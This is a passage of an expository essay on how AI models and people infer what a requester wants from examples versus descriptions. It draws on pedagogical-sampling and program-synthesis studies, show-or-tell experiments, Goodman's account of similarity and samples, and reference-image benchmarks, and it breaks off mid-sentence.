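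We can compare the two mistakes using the scores from the game with Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, where asking was better than guessing whenever the chance of being right was below 3/4. Suppose the woman took the first note that came to hand from those she wanted. The correct probability for N is then 2/3, so the model should ask, which earns 5 points. But if it assumes that she chose carefully, it gives N a probability of 4/5 and guesses. It expects 20 × 4/5 − 10 = 6 points but will average 20 × 2/3 − 10 ≈ 3.3, about 1.7 fewer than it would get by asking. If she did choose carefully and the model treats the note as random, it asks an unnecessary question and gets 5 points instead of an average of 6, which is a smaller loss.

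Even when a teacher chooses an example carefully, a listener can infer too much from what it leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching speeds up learning but limits the hypotheses that children consider. In their experiments, preschoolers explored less after a demonstration by a knowledgeable teacher than after the same demonstration by someone without that knowledge. The children could reasonably think that a teacher who knew of more to show would have shown it. A model that reads a single reference file this way will assume the user doesn't want anything the file leaves out.

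### Teaching with a single necklace

In the rectangle game, the examples are parts of the thing to learn. But someone who offers a finished letter or report as an example wants the reader to pick out a few of its features and ignore the rest. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, using necklaces of ten beads, each orange or green. Each fictional village liked three motifs, which were patterns of two or three beads, and bought only necklaces that contained all three. In the first experiment, 151 people each visited 18 villages. At each village, they saw the motifs it liked and made one necklace to teach them to an apprentice.

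There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of three motifs, so Ham and colleagues could solve the teaching equations exactly. Write the colours as 0 and 1, and suppose the village likes 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0001100011 and 0000000111 both contain all three motifs, but the first also fits 46 wrong sets, while the second fits only 13. A helpful teacher will tend to choose the second, which also looks simpler.

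Ham and colleagues estimated each necklace's algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and found that teachers' necklaces were simpler on average than valid necklaces picked at random. The pedagogical model's necklaces were also simpler than random ones, although its equations have no term for simplicity. The model favours simple necklaces only because they leave fewer wrong interpretations.

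But the teachers' necklaces were even simpler. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, while the model favored 1000000101. In the human version, the motifs appear one after another in that order, starting from the left. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for this layout to the pedagogical model, it fit the teachers' choices better than any alternative. A model that favored simple necklaces without considering the learner did worse than the original.

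In the second experiment, 295 people played the apprentice. They saw one necklace per village and had to name the three motifs and make two new necklaces. Human teachers had made a third of the necklaces, the pedagogical model had made another third, and the rest were random valid ones. The learners didn't know which were which. They named the most motifs when a person had made the necklace, fewer when the model had, and fewest when it was random. The human examples also helped them make their own necklaces, but the model's examples were not reliably better than random ones for this task.

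Even so, the learners named only about one motif in three on average. Ham and colleagues calculated a similar rate for a learner who treats the necklace as a random valid one and reasons perfectly from there, so most of the failure is due to how little one necklace can convey. Some of it may be carelessness, because on 30% of trials people named a motif that wasn't in the necklace. The advantage of the human examples is harder to explain. Teachers and learners both knew the rules of the game, but the teachers also seem to have known that people read from left to right, which the equations didn't include.

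### Programs that guess what the user meant

*Program synthesis* means automatically writing a program from a specification, often a few examples. Microsoft Excel's FlashFill does this for spreadsheets. If you type "G" next to "Gordon Freeman", it infers the rule "take the first letter of the first word" and fills in the rest of the column.

Program synthesizers usually choose among the programs that fit by preferring some kinds of program in advance, which can go wrong. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to avoid fixed text. Given "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Pu, Ellis and colleagues instead propose asking why the user would have picked this example, and build the synthesizer as an RSA listener. L₀ accepts any program that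 fits the examples, S₁ chooses examples that lead L₀ to the right program, and L₁ reasons about S₁.

They first work through a small case by hand. A user has in mind an unbroken segment in a row of four cells, and says that the second and third cells are in it. Four segments fit, and L₀ gives each a probability of 1/4. L₁ gives 0.31 to the segment that covers just those two cells, and 0.28, 0.21 and 0.19 to the longer ones. The increase is small, but it gives a synthesizer that shows only its best guess a basis for choosing the right one.

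The main study used patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid, with 17,976 possible programs. Forty-eight people tried to get two robots to reproduce ten patterns each by placing a few symbols on an empty grid. After every symbol, the robot displayed its best guess. The white robot was L₀ and the blue one was L₁, but participants knew them only by colour. They typically used about five or six symbols with the blue robot, an average of 2.8 fewer than with the white one, and 77% found the blue robot easier. Pu and colleagues hadn't trained it on any human examples. People also did about as well with the blue robot as the model's ideal speaker did, which suggests that they were already choosing symbols for a listener who would consider why they had chosen them.

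Exact RSA inference requires comparing every program with every possible example, which is infeasible for most real languages. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoided this by using RSA to produce training data. They worked with regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text. One neural network proposed example strings for a target expression, and another proposed rival expressions that would fit them. They then used RSA to pick the string that best separated the target from its rivals. They trained both networks on the results and repeated the process.

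Eleven participants then tried to convey 340 expressions, giving up to ten examples of each, one at a time. The table shows how often the synthesizer found the right expression.

| Synthesizer | Success within ten examples |
|---|---|
| Trained on random examples | 43.4% |
| Then tuned on people's examples for 400 expressions | 58.7% |
| Then tuned on examples picked by RSA | 66.1% |

The gap between the last two is small enough to be chance, but the gap between the first and last is not. One case is much like the thank-you note. A participant wanted strings with a 4 followed by at least two As, and gave a 4 followed by a long row of As as an example. The synthesizer trained on random examples returned "at least one A". The one trained with RSA returned "at least two", which makes sense because someone who was happy with one A would probably have shown "4A".

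For a single example, the reasoning can be much simpler than the full RSA calculation. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) replaced that calculation with one fixed ranking of all programs. The synthesizer finds some programs that fit the examples and returns the highest-ranked one. This was orders of magnitude faster and still beat a literal synthesizer with human users. They also proved that, with only one example, the ranking orders programs the same way as the full calculation. For the thank-you note, the ranking just puts N above B.

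In both user studies, people saw a guess after every example and could respond to it. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on this feedback, which people don't get when they send one example and leave the model to work.

### Do the two sides have the same rules in mind?

The teaching equations assume that the teacher and the learner consider the same rules and give them the same priors. The result in the garden example changes if they also consider a third rule, that she wants only invitations, and give each rule a prior of 1/3. A thank-you note immediately rules out the new rule, but the rule still affects which example a person with the broad rule in mind would choose. An invitation no longer proves the broad rule, because it is now as ambiguous as a thank-you note. She will therefore choose either with probability 1/2 in the first round and every later one, so belief in N stays at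 2/3 however long the reasoning goes on.

If she is thinking of all three rules and the model considers only two, the model can misunderstand her. When she wants both kinds of note, she will send a thank-you note half the time, and the model will take it as strong evidence that she wants only thank-you notes. More rounds of reasoning will make the model more confident in the mistake. She can avoid this by sending one of each kind. Six-year-olds seem to understand this principle. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, children who had to teach a fact about all dogs tended to choose three different breeds over three dalmatians.

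Shafto and colleagues recognize that a teacher may be wrong about what the learner is thinking. It is one reason their teacher merely favours the best example and doesn't always choose it. But the learner then has to know how strongly the teacher favours it, which is the value of α. Starting from strong sampling, one round of teaching inference gives

P(N | t) = (1 + 3^α) / (2 + 3^α).

This is 2/3 at α = 0, 4/5 at α = 1 and 10/11 at α = 2. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, and Ham and colleagues estimated it separately for each teacher from 18 necklaces. A model with one thank-you note can't make such an estimate. Suppose it assigns equal probability to her having picked at random (α = 0) and having chosen helpfully (α = 1). The probability of a thank-you note is 3/4 in the first case and 5/8 in the second, so seeing one lowers the probability that she chose helpfully only from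 1/2 to 5/11. The probability of N is then 8/11, or about 0.73. With the scores from the block-building game, the model should still ask.

Priors are just as hard to share. Designers of program synthesizers long wrote special-purpose languages that contained only the programs users were likely to want. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) instead use a language model's probabilities over ordinary Python programs. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses an input for which the remaining candidate programs give different outputs, then asks for the correct one. On the CodeARC benchmark, it was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model alone. But they prove that it returns a wrong program whenever one with a higher prior than the right program fits every answer so far, and they found that the language model's poorly calibrated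 prior limited its accuracy.

With this method, the system picks the inputs, so it can't learn anything from the user's choice of example, as it could with pedagogical sampling. But it also doesn't need a value for α. In the garden example, the system would ask about an invitation, and the answer would show whether the rule is N or B, regardless of how she had picked the note.

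## When do people teach better by showing than by telling?

The rational speech act model describes a speaker choosing among words, and the teaching equations describe a teacher choosing among examples. Most people with a request to make can do either, and one formula covers both. Let s be a signal, which may be an example or a description. A speaker with rule h in mind should prefer the signal with the highest value of

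U(s) = log P_listener(h | s) − D(s),

where P_listener(h | s) is the probability that the listener arrives at h after receiving s, and D(s) is the effort of producing it.

Take the woman with the community garden again, who wants a language model to find the other thank-you notes in her files. She can send one note, picked at random from those she wants, which leads to the right rule 2/3 of the time. Or she can ask for "the acknowledgements", which is what people at the garden call thank-you notes. Suppose a listener who shares this use of the word finds the right rule 90% of the time, and a listener who doesn't is right only 50% of the time. If q is the chance that they share the word, the description succeeds with probability

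0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q.

This is greater than 2/3 once q exceeds about 42%. So if the word and the note take equal effort, she should use the word even if the chance that the listener knows it is slightly below half, because a single note isn't a very good guide either. If she instead wants to maximize the average logarithm of the listener's belief over the two kinds of listener, the threshold rises to 49%, because the logarithm counts a fall in belief more heavily than an equal gain.

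Effort can change which option is better. When the listener certainly shares her terms, the description's advantage is log 0.9 − log(2/3), or about 0.30. If D is more than 0.30 higher for writing the description than for attaching the note, she should attach the note.

The threshold also depends on how well the example works. With the same two figures for the description, it moves as follows.

| How often the example succeeds | Telling wins if the chance of shared terms exceeds |
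|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 67% | 42% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% (telling never wins) |

Psychologists have tested both parts of this comparison, by taking away the shared terms and by making the rule harder to infer from examples.

### Teachers who can't see what the learner sees

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had pairs of people play an online game. The learner steered a robot around a screen and collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The shapes lay in four clusters, and a round lasted 8 seconds, long enough to visit only one cluster. Circles gained points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing. Colour also affected an object's value, and the best objects were pink circles for half of the players and yellow circles for the rest.

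The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the points. The teacher saw the points and could help after each round by typing messages or by replaying the round while the learner watched. The teacher's score didn't count, so a teacher could pick up a bad object to teach the learner something. Some teachers also saw the shapes and colours, while others saw only where the objects were and what they were worth. The table shows the learners' average final scores for the 164 pairs.

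| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes seem not to have helped. People who could see the points averaged 168 out of a possible 186.

Teachers who saw the shapes wrote messages such as "pink is high positive", and about 24% of their words, excluding very common ones, named a shape or a colour. The figure was 2% for the other teachers, who described objects by position or by the order in which the learner had collected them, as in "first one was -7". To use such a message, the learner has to remember what the object looked like, match it to the number and then work out a rule from a few such cases. Learning from a demonstration requires the same inference, but with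 less to keep track of.

Hiding the shapes made no such difference to the demonstrations. Most of the teachers who gave them simply played for the highest score, and they could pick up a circle without needing a word for it.

When both players could see the shapes, the two methods produced almost equal scores but different mistakes. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices in the last three rounds to estimate how much that learner valued each shape, colour and combination. Learners who had watched demonstrations valued circles in general more than the other learners did. Only learners whose teachers could describe the shapes gave enough weight to the best combination of colour and shape. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 and one was worth 2. Messages also left things out, since many teachers named the most valuable objects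 immediately but said only much later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

### Harder rules

A 2023 follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, also called *Show or tell?*, varied the difficulty of the rule. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow, and each of the eight kinds was worth +1 or −1. The easiest rule depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". An intermediate rule combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

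Among 208 pairs, learners knew less about harder rules whether the teacher used language or demonstrations, but the decline was steeper with demonstrations. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the easiest rule, 2.3 times for the intermediate rule and 3.6 times for the hardest. In the earlier table, a harder rule lowers the example's success rate, so telling works better than showing even at a lower chance that the teacher and learner share terms.

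The learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that all triangles are good and nothing else is. Learners simplified the hardest rule however they were taught, but those who watched demonstrations simplified the intermediate one as well. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have taught a simpler rule on purpose, to get the learner scoring sooner.

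A second experiment, with 284 pairs, dropped the hardest rule and hid the features from some of the teachers. Hiding the features again hurt the typed messages but not the demonstrations. Every group of learners knew the one-feature rule well by the end. But those with messages from teachers who couldn't see the features scored lower along the way than those who watched demonstrations, which suggests that they learned it later. For the intermediate rule, only the learners whose teachers could name the features did well. One teacher who couldn't see the features typed the value of every object in every round, so these teachers did have the information, but it took a lot of effort to convey.

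Showing had the clearest advantage over telling when the rule was simple and the teacher had no words for the features that mattered. When the teacher lacked those words and the rule was harder, neither method worked well.

The players' difficulty ratings also differed. With the intermediate rule, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. With messages, teachers and learners agreed that the game was easy if the teacher could see the features and hard otherwise. A demonstration can therefore seem easy to the teacher because most of the effort falls on the learner. Under the principle of least collaborative effort, D(s) should include the learner's effort too.

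The demonstrations in these games could probably have been better. In the second experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, whereas a teacher following the pedagogical model would sometimes give up points to collect an object that separates two likely rules. People can do something like this when asked. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people told to show a task to someone else revisited squares on a grid 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. The Sumers experiments therefore compare telling with the demonstrations people usually give, and a more careful demonstrator might narrow the gap.

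### Agents that start without a language

People already have words for pink and circle, which gives language an advantage in these games. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) removed that advantage by training pairs of neural networks that began with no shared language. Each colour and shape had a value. The teacher network was given the values, and the student network had to pick the best of three objects. Some teachers sent up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, which had no meaning at first. Others sent two demonstrations, each consisting of three objects and the teacher's choice among them. Each pair trained together for 128,000 games.

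When the networks faced combinations of values they hadn't met in training, the demonstrations worked better with three colours and three shapes, but the symbols worked better with four or more of each. The symbols' performance stayed nearly level up to five of each and dropped slightly at six, while the demonstrations got steadily worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows so fast. Going from three colours and three shapes to six of each raises the number of ways to choose three objects from 84 to 7,140, while the number of useful statements such as "red is good" only doubles, from 6 to 12.

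So language can work better for harder tasks even when the parties start with no words. But these parties had many games in which to invent words, and two strangers with one request don't have that opportunity.

The result for the easiest game is less convincing. Three colour values and three shape values can be assigned in only 36 ways, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The pairs that used symbols did about as well as the others on those assignments but worse on the rest, so they seem to have memorised a code for the cases they knew. That doesn't fit well with another experiment, in which Yu and colleagues gave the teacher less and less training data. When the teacher had seen only 5% of the assignments, students given demonstrations did no better than chance, while those given symbols still did much better. The human results don't clearly favour demonstrations for easy rules either,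 unless the teacher lacks the words.

The teachers with the least training used only two messages between them for all their assignments, so each message had to mean something general, perhaps that red and blue are good. A demonstration always contains particular objects, and a teacher who doesn't know the task well may choose them badly. The same should apply to someone who knows roughly what they want but has no good example of it.

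### One action or a general rule

In all of these games, the teacher tries to get a rule across. Sometimes a speaker cares more about what the listener does next. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models this with a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. The guide can give an "instruction", which names one action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom, or a "description", which gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is −2". Both are in words, but the instruction resembles an example because it tells the listener what to do in one case and leaves them to work out why.

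The guide can see the patch of mushrooms in front of the tourist but not the patches the tourist will visit later. If the tourist will visit H patches in total, the average value of saying u is

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u).

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in this patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average of that reward over the patches that might come later. The formula counts the results of the tourist's choices rather than the tourist's belief in the right rule.

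A made-up example shows how H matters. If naming the mushroom earns 2 points in this patch and 0.4 in each later one, where that mushroom may not grow, and describing a feature earns 1.2 points now and 1 in each later patch, then naming is better over two patches (2.4 points to 2.2) but describing is better over three (3.2 to 2.8). In one of the simulations by Sumers and colleagues, the guide who looks furthest ahead tells the tourist about green mushrooms even though the current patch has none, because green matters most in later patches.

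The 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, behaved much as the model predicts. They preferred to name a mushroom when the tourist would visit only one patch, and to describe a feature when the tourist would visit more than one. Unlike the model, which is based only on rewards, they also chose true descriptions over exaggerated ones, even when the exaggeration would have earned the tourist more.

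A listener can use the form of the advice to judge how far it applies. Sumers and colleagues calculated how well different listeners would do in future patches after receiving the participants' advice. A listener who took the advice literally would earn an average of 0.79 points per patch, while one who inferred both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was thinking would earn 0.94. Listeners who assumed the guide was planning for a fixed number of patches would earn 0.83 and 0.91. In earlier simulations, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, found that a listener who overestimates how far ahead the guide is looking can do worse than a literal one, because it treats advice about one patch as a general rule.

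By this reasoning, someone who checks an AI agent's every step can tell it what to do next, while someone who leaves it to work alone should explain what they value. But the model assumes that the guide and tourist attach the same meanings to the words, and that assumption failed in the colour-and-shape games when the teachers couldn't see the features.

### When people add examples to a description

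Outside the laboratory, people can describe a task and give examples of it in the same message. Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, studied how much the examples add. They recruited 242 people and gave one member of each pair, the sender, a small computing task presented as a long story. For instance, the task of finding the largest number in a list was presented as a search for the flat that allows the latest rent payment. The sender rewrote the task in plain, general terms for the receiver, and both then answered four test cases. Some senders saw five worked examples with the story and were told to include examples of their own.

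Senders who saw examples got 0.60 more of the four test cases right, a clear effect. Their receivers got only 0.25 more right after adjusting for how well the sender had understood the task, which could be chance (p = 0.08). So the examples mainly helped the sender understand the task. A user making a request presumably already knows what they want, but writing out an example may still reveal something they haven't decided.

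The effect on receivers was small partly because people didn't give very good examples. A third of the senders who had been asked for examples never sent any. The examples were all correct in only about 40% of the descriptions that included any. Receivers also did worse when the sender had copied examples from the story instead of inventing new ones.

The descriptions were often wrong too. In a sample of 100, Pickering and colleagues judged that 45 contained everything the receiver needed and that 31 described a different task from the one intended. One task was to say whether some $1 and $5 notes could make up an exact sum, but a sender described it as saying whether "you have the exact amount needed." Another was to count the even numbers in a list, but many people listed them instead. A single example, such as 1, 4, 6, 8 → 3, would have prevented that mistake.

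In a second study, 95 people described everyday tasks, such as working out a bill with special offers, to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Requiring some of them to include examples raised the number of test cases that GPT-4's code got right by 0.42 out of four, but made no difference when GPT-4 answered the cases directly. When all of a person's examples were wrong, GPT-4 answered 0.93 fewer of the four cases correctly than when all of them were right. Half of the non-programmers' descriptions and 38% of the programmers' included at least one wrong example.

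These studies compare a description alone with a description plus examples, so they don't show how well examples work alone. They suggest that estimates of how often an example succeeds should include the chance that the person makes a mistake in writing it. Attaching something that already exists avoids that risk.

### How far do these results extend?

The shapes in the 2023 experiments had three features with two values each, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Every feature had an ordinary name. Someone who asks for a letter in a certain tone cares about features that are harder to count and name and may vary by degrees.

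Examples can teach better than descriptions when the difference to be taught is one of degree. In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019) modelled a verbal explanation as a noisy channel: the teacher sends rule h, but the learner may receive a different rule, h′. The probability of receiving h′ is proportional to exp(ησ), where σ is the correlation between the two rules' answers across all cases and η is the *verbal effort* the teacher puts in.

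Suppose there are only two candidate rules and η is 5. If their answers are uncorrelated, the learner receives the right rule 99% of the time. If they agree on nearly everything, with σ = 0.9, the learner receives the right one only 62% of the time, and the teacher would have to raise η to 22 to reach 90%. Two rules with slightly different length cutoffs are an example. It is easy to say that length matters, but it takes much more care to say exactly where the cutoff is. A few examples on either side can show where it is, provided the learner can see the difference.

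Moskvichev and colleagues also had people teach categories of cartoon fish with words, pictures or both. Adding irrelevant features to the fish affected teaching with words less than teaching with pictures, while making the categories look more alike affected teaching with pictures less. Comparisons like this are unusual. According to *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), research on category learning has mostly used visual examples, without a teacher or verbal explanations.

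Demonstrations may also be more useful for teaching physical skills. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and surgery rely heavily on them despite having large technical vocabularies. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, people remembered a series of actions with objects better if they saw someone perform them. This helped them remember which objects to use only when the objects weren't already in front of them, so part of the benefit came from information that was otherwise missing. The advantage of examples is less obvious in more abstract subjects. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), worked examples didn't produce significantly larger immediate gains than a lecture script. But the examples included explanations, so both groups learned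 partly from words.

The games also prevented things that people normally do. Learners couldn't ask questions, and the pairs couldn't agree on names for things as the tangram players did. Teachers in the demonstration groups couldn't point at a shape and say what mattered about it, which would have given learners the missing term and the example together.

Examples and descriptions probably both work less well for a request about tone or style. With more features, more rules fit any one example, so the example is less likely to succeed. Descriptions are also less reliable, because the parties are less likely to mean the same thing by "warm" or "professional" than by "pink" or "circle". We can't tell from these games which method gets worse faster, because the players already agreed on the words for every feature they could both see.

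## What is being asked for when someone says "make it like this one"?

The players in the colour-and-shape games knew that only a few features could matter. Someone who attaches a poster to a prompt and writes "make ours like this one" doesn't narrow the features down for the model. The poster has colours, lettering, a size, a subject, a mood and a printer's name in the corner, and the new poster could resemble it in any of these.

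### Why likeness alone specifies nothing

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman of the rational speech act model) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that we learn nothing from hearing that two things are alike, because any two things have some property in common. If similarity required sharing every property, no two things would be similar.

Goodman showed that counting shared properties also fails to measure how alike two things are, if any group of things counts as a property. If the woman with the community garden has n documents, any two of them share 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because a group containing both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. With four documents, every pair shares four groups, so by this count two thank-you notes are no more alike than a thank-you note and a letter to the council.

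Most of these groups are silly, but Goodman argues that counting only the important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance changes with the person and the moment. At an airport check-in, the pilot cares about how much the bags weigh, while the passenger cares about who owns them. Another example has three glasses, two containing clear liquid and one containing red. The clear ones seem most alike, but if one of them holds hydrochloric acid and the red liquid is dyed water, a thirsty person will group them differently.

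Goodman concluded that "is similar to" is little more than a blank to fill in. Psychologists have found more use for the notion. In 1977 Amos Tversky proposed measuring the similarity of a and b as

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A),

where A and B are their sets of features and f measures how much a set of features matters. The first term rewards shared features, and the other two subtract for features that only one of them has. The numbers θ, α and β, which are never negative, set the balance.

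Suppose a web page has just two features, its layout and its wording, and θ, α and β are all 1. If layout has a weight of 3 and wording a weight of 1, a page with the same layout and new words scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A page with the same words in a new layout scores 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. Similarity can therefore be calculated exactly, but only after someone chooses the weights, and a person who says "make it like this one" leaves that choice to the model.

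### What a sample is a sample of

People buy cloth from samples without much trouble, and Goodman explained how in *Languages of Art* (1968) with the idea of *exemplification*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) notes that he defined it as "possession plus reference", meaning that a sample exemplifies a property if it has that property and also refers to it. A tailor's swatch has a colour, a weave, a size and a shape, but in the shop it refers only to the colour and the weave.

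Goodman, in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), tells a story about what happens when people don't share an understanding of which features of a sample to copy. Mrs Tricias orders material for a chair and a sofa and insists that it be exactly like the sample. The shop sends several hundred two-by-three-inch pieces with zigzag edges, just like the sample. Some months later she chooses a chocolate cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests. The baker, whose husband runs the textile shop, has learned from his experience and delivers one huge cake.

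Size didn't count for the swatch but did for the cupcake, and nobody could tell this by examining either one. Mrs Tricias relied on how people normally buy cloth and cakes. The same object can also be a sample of different things on different occasions. If someone holds up the swatch to answer the question "What is an upholsterer's sample?", its size and shape do count.

Some references also have more properties that might matter than others. Goodman compares a Hokusai drawing of a mountain with a stock-market chart that has the same line. Only the line's height matters in the chart, while its thickness and every other feature also matter in the drawing. A chart is therefore a fairly safe reference to give a model, but the user could like almost anything about a drawing or a poem.

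When a user sends a reference to an AI system, the model has to use the task and the usual practice in that kind of work to judge what to copy, as a tailor uses the customs of the trade. The model has presumably learned some of that practice from its training data. The table gives rough tendencies, and people could reasonably dispute most of the entries.

| Reference | Usually a sample of | Usually not a sample of | Often unclear |
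|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft | Everything except the change requested | Its typing errors | Whether an odd phrase was deliberate |
| Code file | Naming, structure, error handling | What the program does | Whether to use the same libraries |
| Named author | Vocabulary, sentence rhythm | Particular plots and characters | Subject matter, period spelling |
| Image | Varies too much to say | Watermark or signature | Subject, colours, composition, medium |

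Practice is probably most settled for drafts and code. Even there, a file may contain a workaround for a fault that somebody has since fixed, and a model that copies the workaround into new code repeats the textile shop's mistake.

Researchers who ask people to judge how alike images are have to specify the kind of likeness they mean. In *Reverse Prompt* (2025), a paper on recovering a prompt from a finished picture, 50 people compared generated images with 40 references. They ranked the images separately for content (such as objects and actions), style (such as colour and lighting), and overall likeness.

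### A page with the right layout and the wrong words

Suppose the woman with the garden likes a local pottery's web page. The page has a wide photograph at the top, then three equal boxes with about fifteen words in each, and opening hours down the right-hand side. She attaches a screenshot and asks for a page like it. The model could return a garden page with the pottery's slogan and telephone number, so she adds "use the layout but not the wording".

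Goodman thought that filling in the blank this way makes the comparison pointless, because saying that two things are alike in having a certain property only says that they both have it. But she still needs the screenshot, because she has named only a dimension, layout. The screenshot gives the model the value, these column widths and this spacing, which she would struggle to put into words. In the same way, the leaf in "the same green as this leaf" supplies the exact shade.

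Her instruction still leaves questions where layout and wording overlap. Text takes up room, so boxes that hold sixty words each won't look like the pottery's. "Opening hours" is wording, but it also labels a part of the layout, and a model that invents a new phrase for it has overcorrected, as Mrs Tricias's baker did. And if the garden has five plots to present, it isn't clear whether the layout to copy is three boxes or one row of equal boxes.

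"Not the wording" is also ambiguous. She might not need the pottery's words, or she might object to them because it would be embarrassing to publish someone else's slogan. Tversky's formula can express only the first meaning. If wording has no weight, a page with the pottery's slogan scores the same as a page without it, and no choice of weights makes a shared feature count against a page, so she has to state the prohibition separately.

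The details she leaves open also differ. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that help people write, code or design, distinguishes three situations. If she doesn't care how many boxes there are, any sensible default will do. If she wants the green of the garden's sign but hasn't said so, the system should propose an interpretation and let her correct it. If she has no view on whether the top picture should be a photograph or a drawing until she sees both, the system should offer her options. The screenshot is the same in all three situations, so the model can't identify which one applies from the screenshot alone.

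### Taking one property and leaving the rest

Ram and colleagues examined 198 papers from eleven human-computer interaction venues and found that systems rarely work out a user's goal from an artefact the user supplies. Most ask the user to describe the outcome, then turn the description into settings. These are research prototypes, so the count is weak evidence of how often people attach files to ordinary chatbots. One exception, Gensors, lets users supply example images when they can't define what they want a camera to notice, such as a toddler "getting into mischief".

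A few design tools let the user say which property counts without writing a sentence. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) describes DesignTrace, in which the designer drags an image onto a category and the system extracts the attributes in that category. The designer can then apply them to a whole picture or to one region of it. The system in *AIdeation* (2025) breaks a picture down into keywords under six headings and can, for instance, restyle a sofa to match a reference the designer has chosen. The headings show which kind of property is meant, as the tailor's trade does for a swatch.

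However, a model that identifies the right property to take may still fail to separate it from the others. *TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image models on about 1,600 requests that draw on reference pictures. One request was for a coffee cup decorated with the floral pattern that a woman in a photograph is wearing. The model has to copy the pattern without the garment or the woman.

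Wang and colleagues split such requests into four operations: keeping a particular thing recognizable, extracting one attribute from its source, applying that attribute to something new, and composing everything into one scene. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about each result, which gave scores from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Keep | Extract | Apply | Compose |
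|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Emu3.5 (open-source) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| OmniGen2 (open-source) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

All nine models did best at composing the scene and worst at either extracting or applying an attribute. A picture can therefore look finished and coherent even when the model has taken the wrong things from the references. Google's narrow lead deserves some caution because the judge is also a Google model. The scores don't show whether a written description of the floral pattern would have worked better than the photograph.

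Wang and colleagues analyzed 200 requests to Emu3.5 step by step to find where the failures began. In 43% of the attribute extractions, the model failed on the full request but succeeded once it no longer had to combine several referenced things. It failed even on the simplest version in only 13%. So it could often identify the attribute in the picture but not carry it through when the request made other demands. Layout can cause similar problems. When a request took the arrangement of a group photograph from a reference, matching the arrangement sometimes made a person look less like themselves or put the same person in twice.

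Adding more references does not always make clear which property matters. Goodman gives an example with three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. A set of three posters can easily be like this, with the first two sharing a typeface, the last two a palette, and the first and last a subject. A model that looks for what all three have in common will find nothing useful, and has to guess whether the user wants a mixture.

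### "Open it like this"

Some things are easier to act out than to find a picture of. Linguists use the term *manner deixis* for expressions such as "like this" that direct attention to how someone performs an action, much as "there" directs attention to a place. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) presents a system that accepts such expressions as instructions for making animated 3D scenes. The user can ask for a door on a castle gate "opening like this" and trace an arc in the air.

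A hand movement has as many irrelevant properties as a swatch, so the system extracts a few that could describe a mechanism. It fits a circle to the path of the palm and takes the centre as the door's pivot. The line through the centre at right angles to the circle becomes the hinge. To estimate how far the door opens and whether it swings back, the system compares two quantities computed from the palm's successive angles θ₁, …, θₙ:

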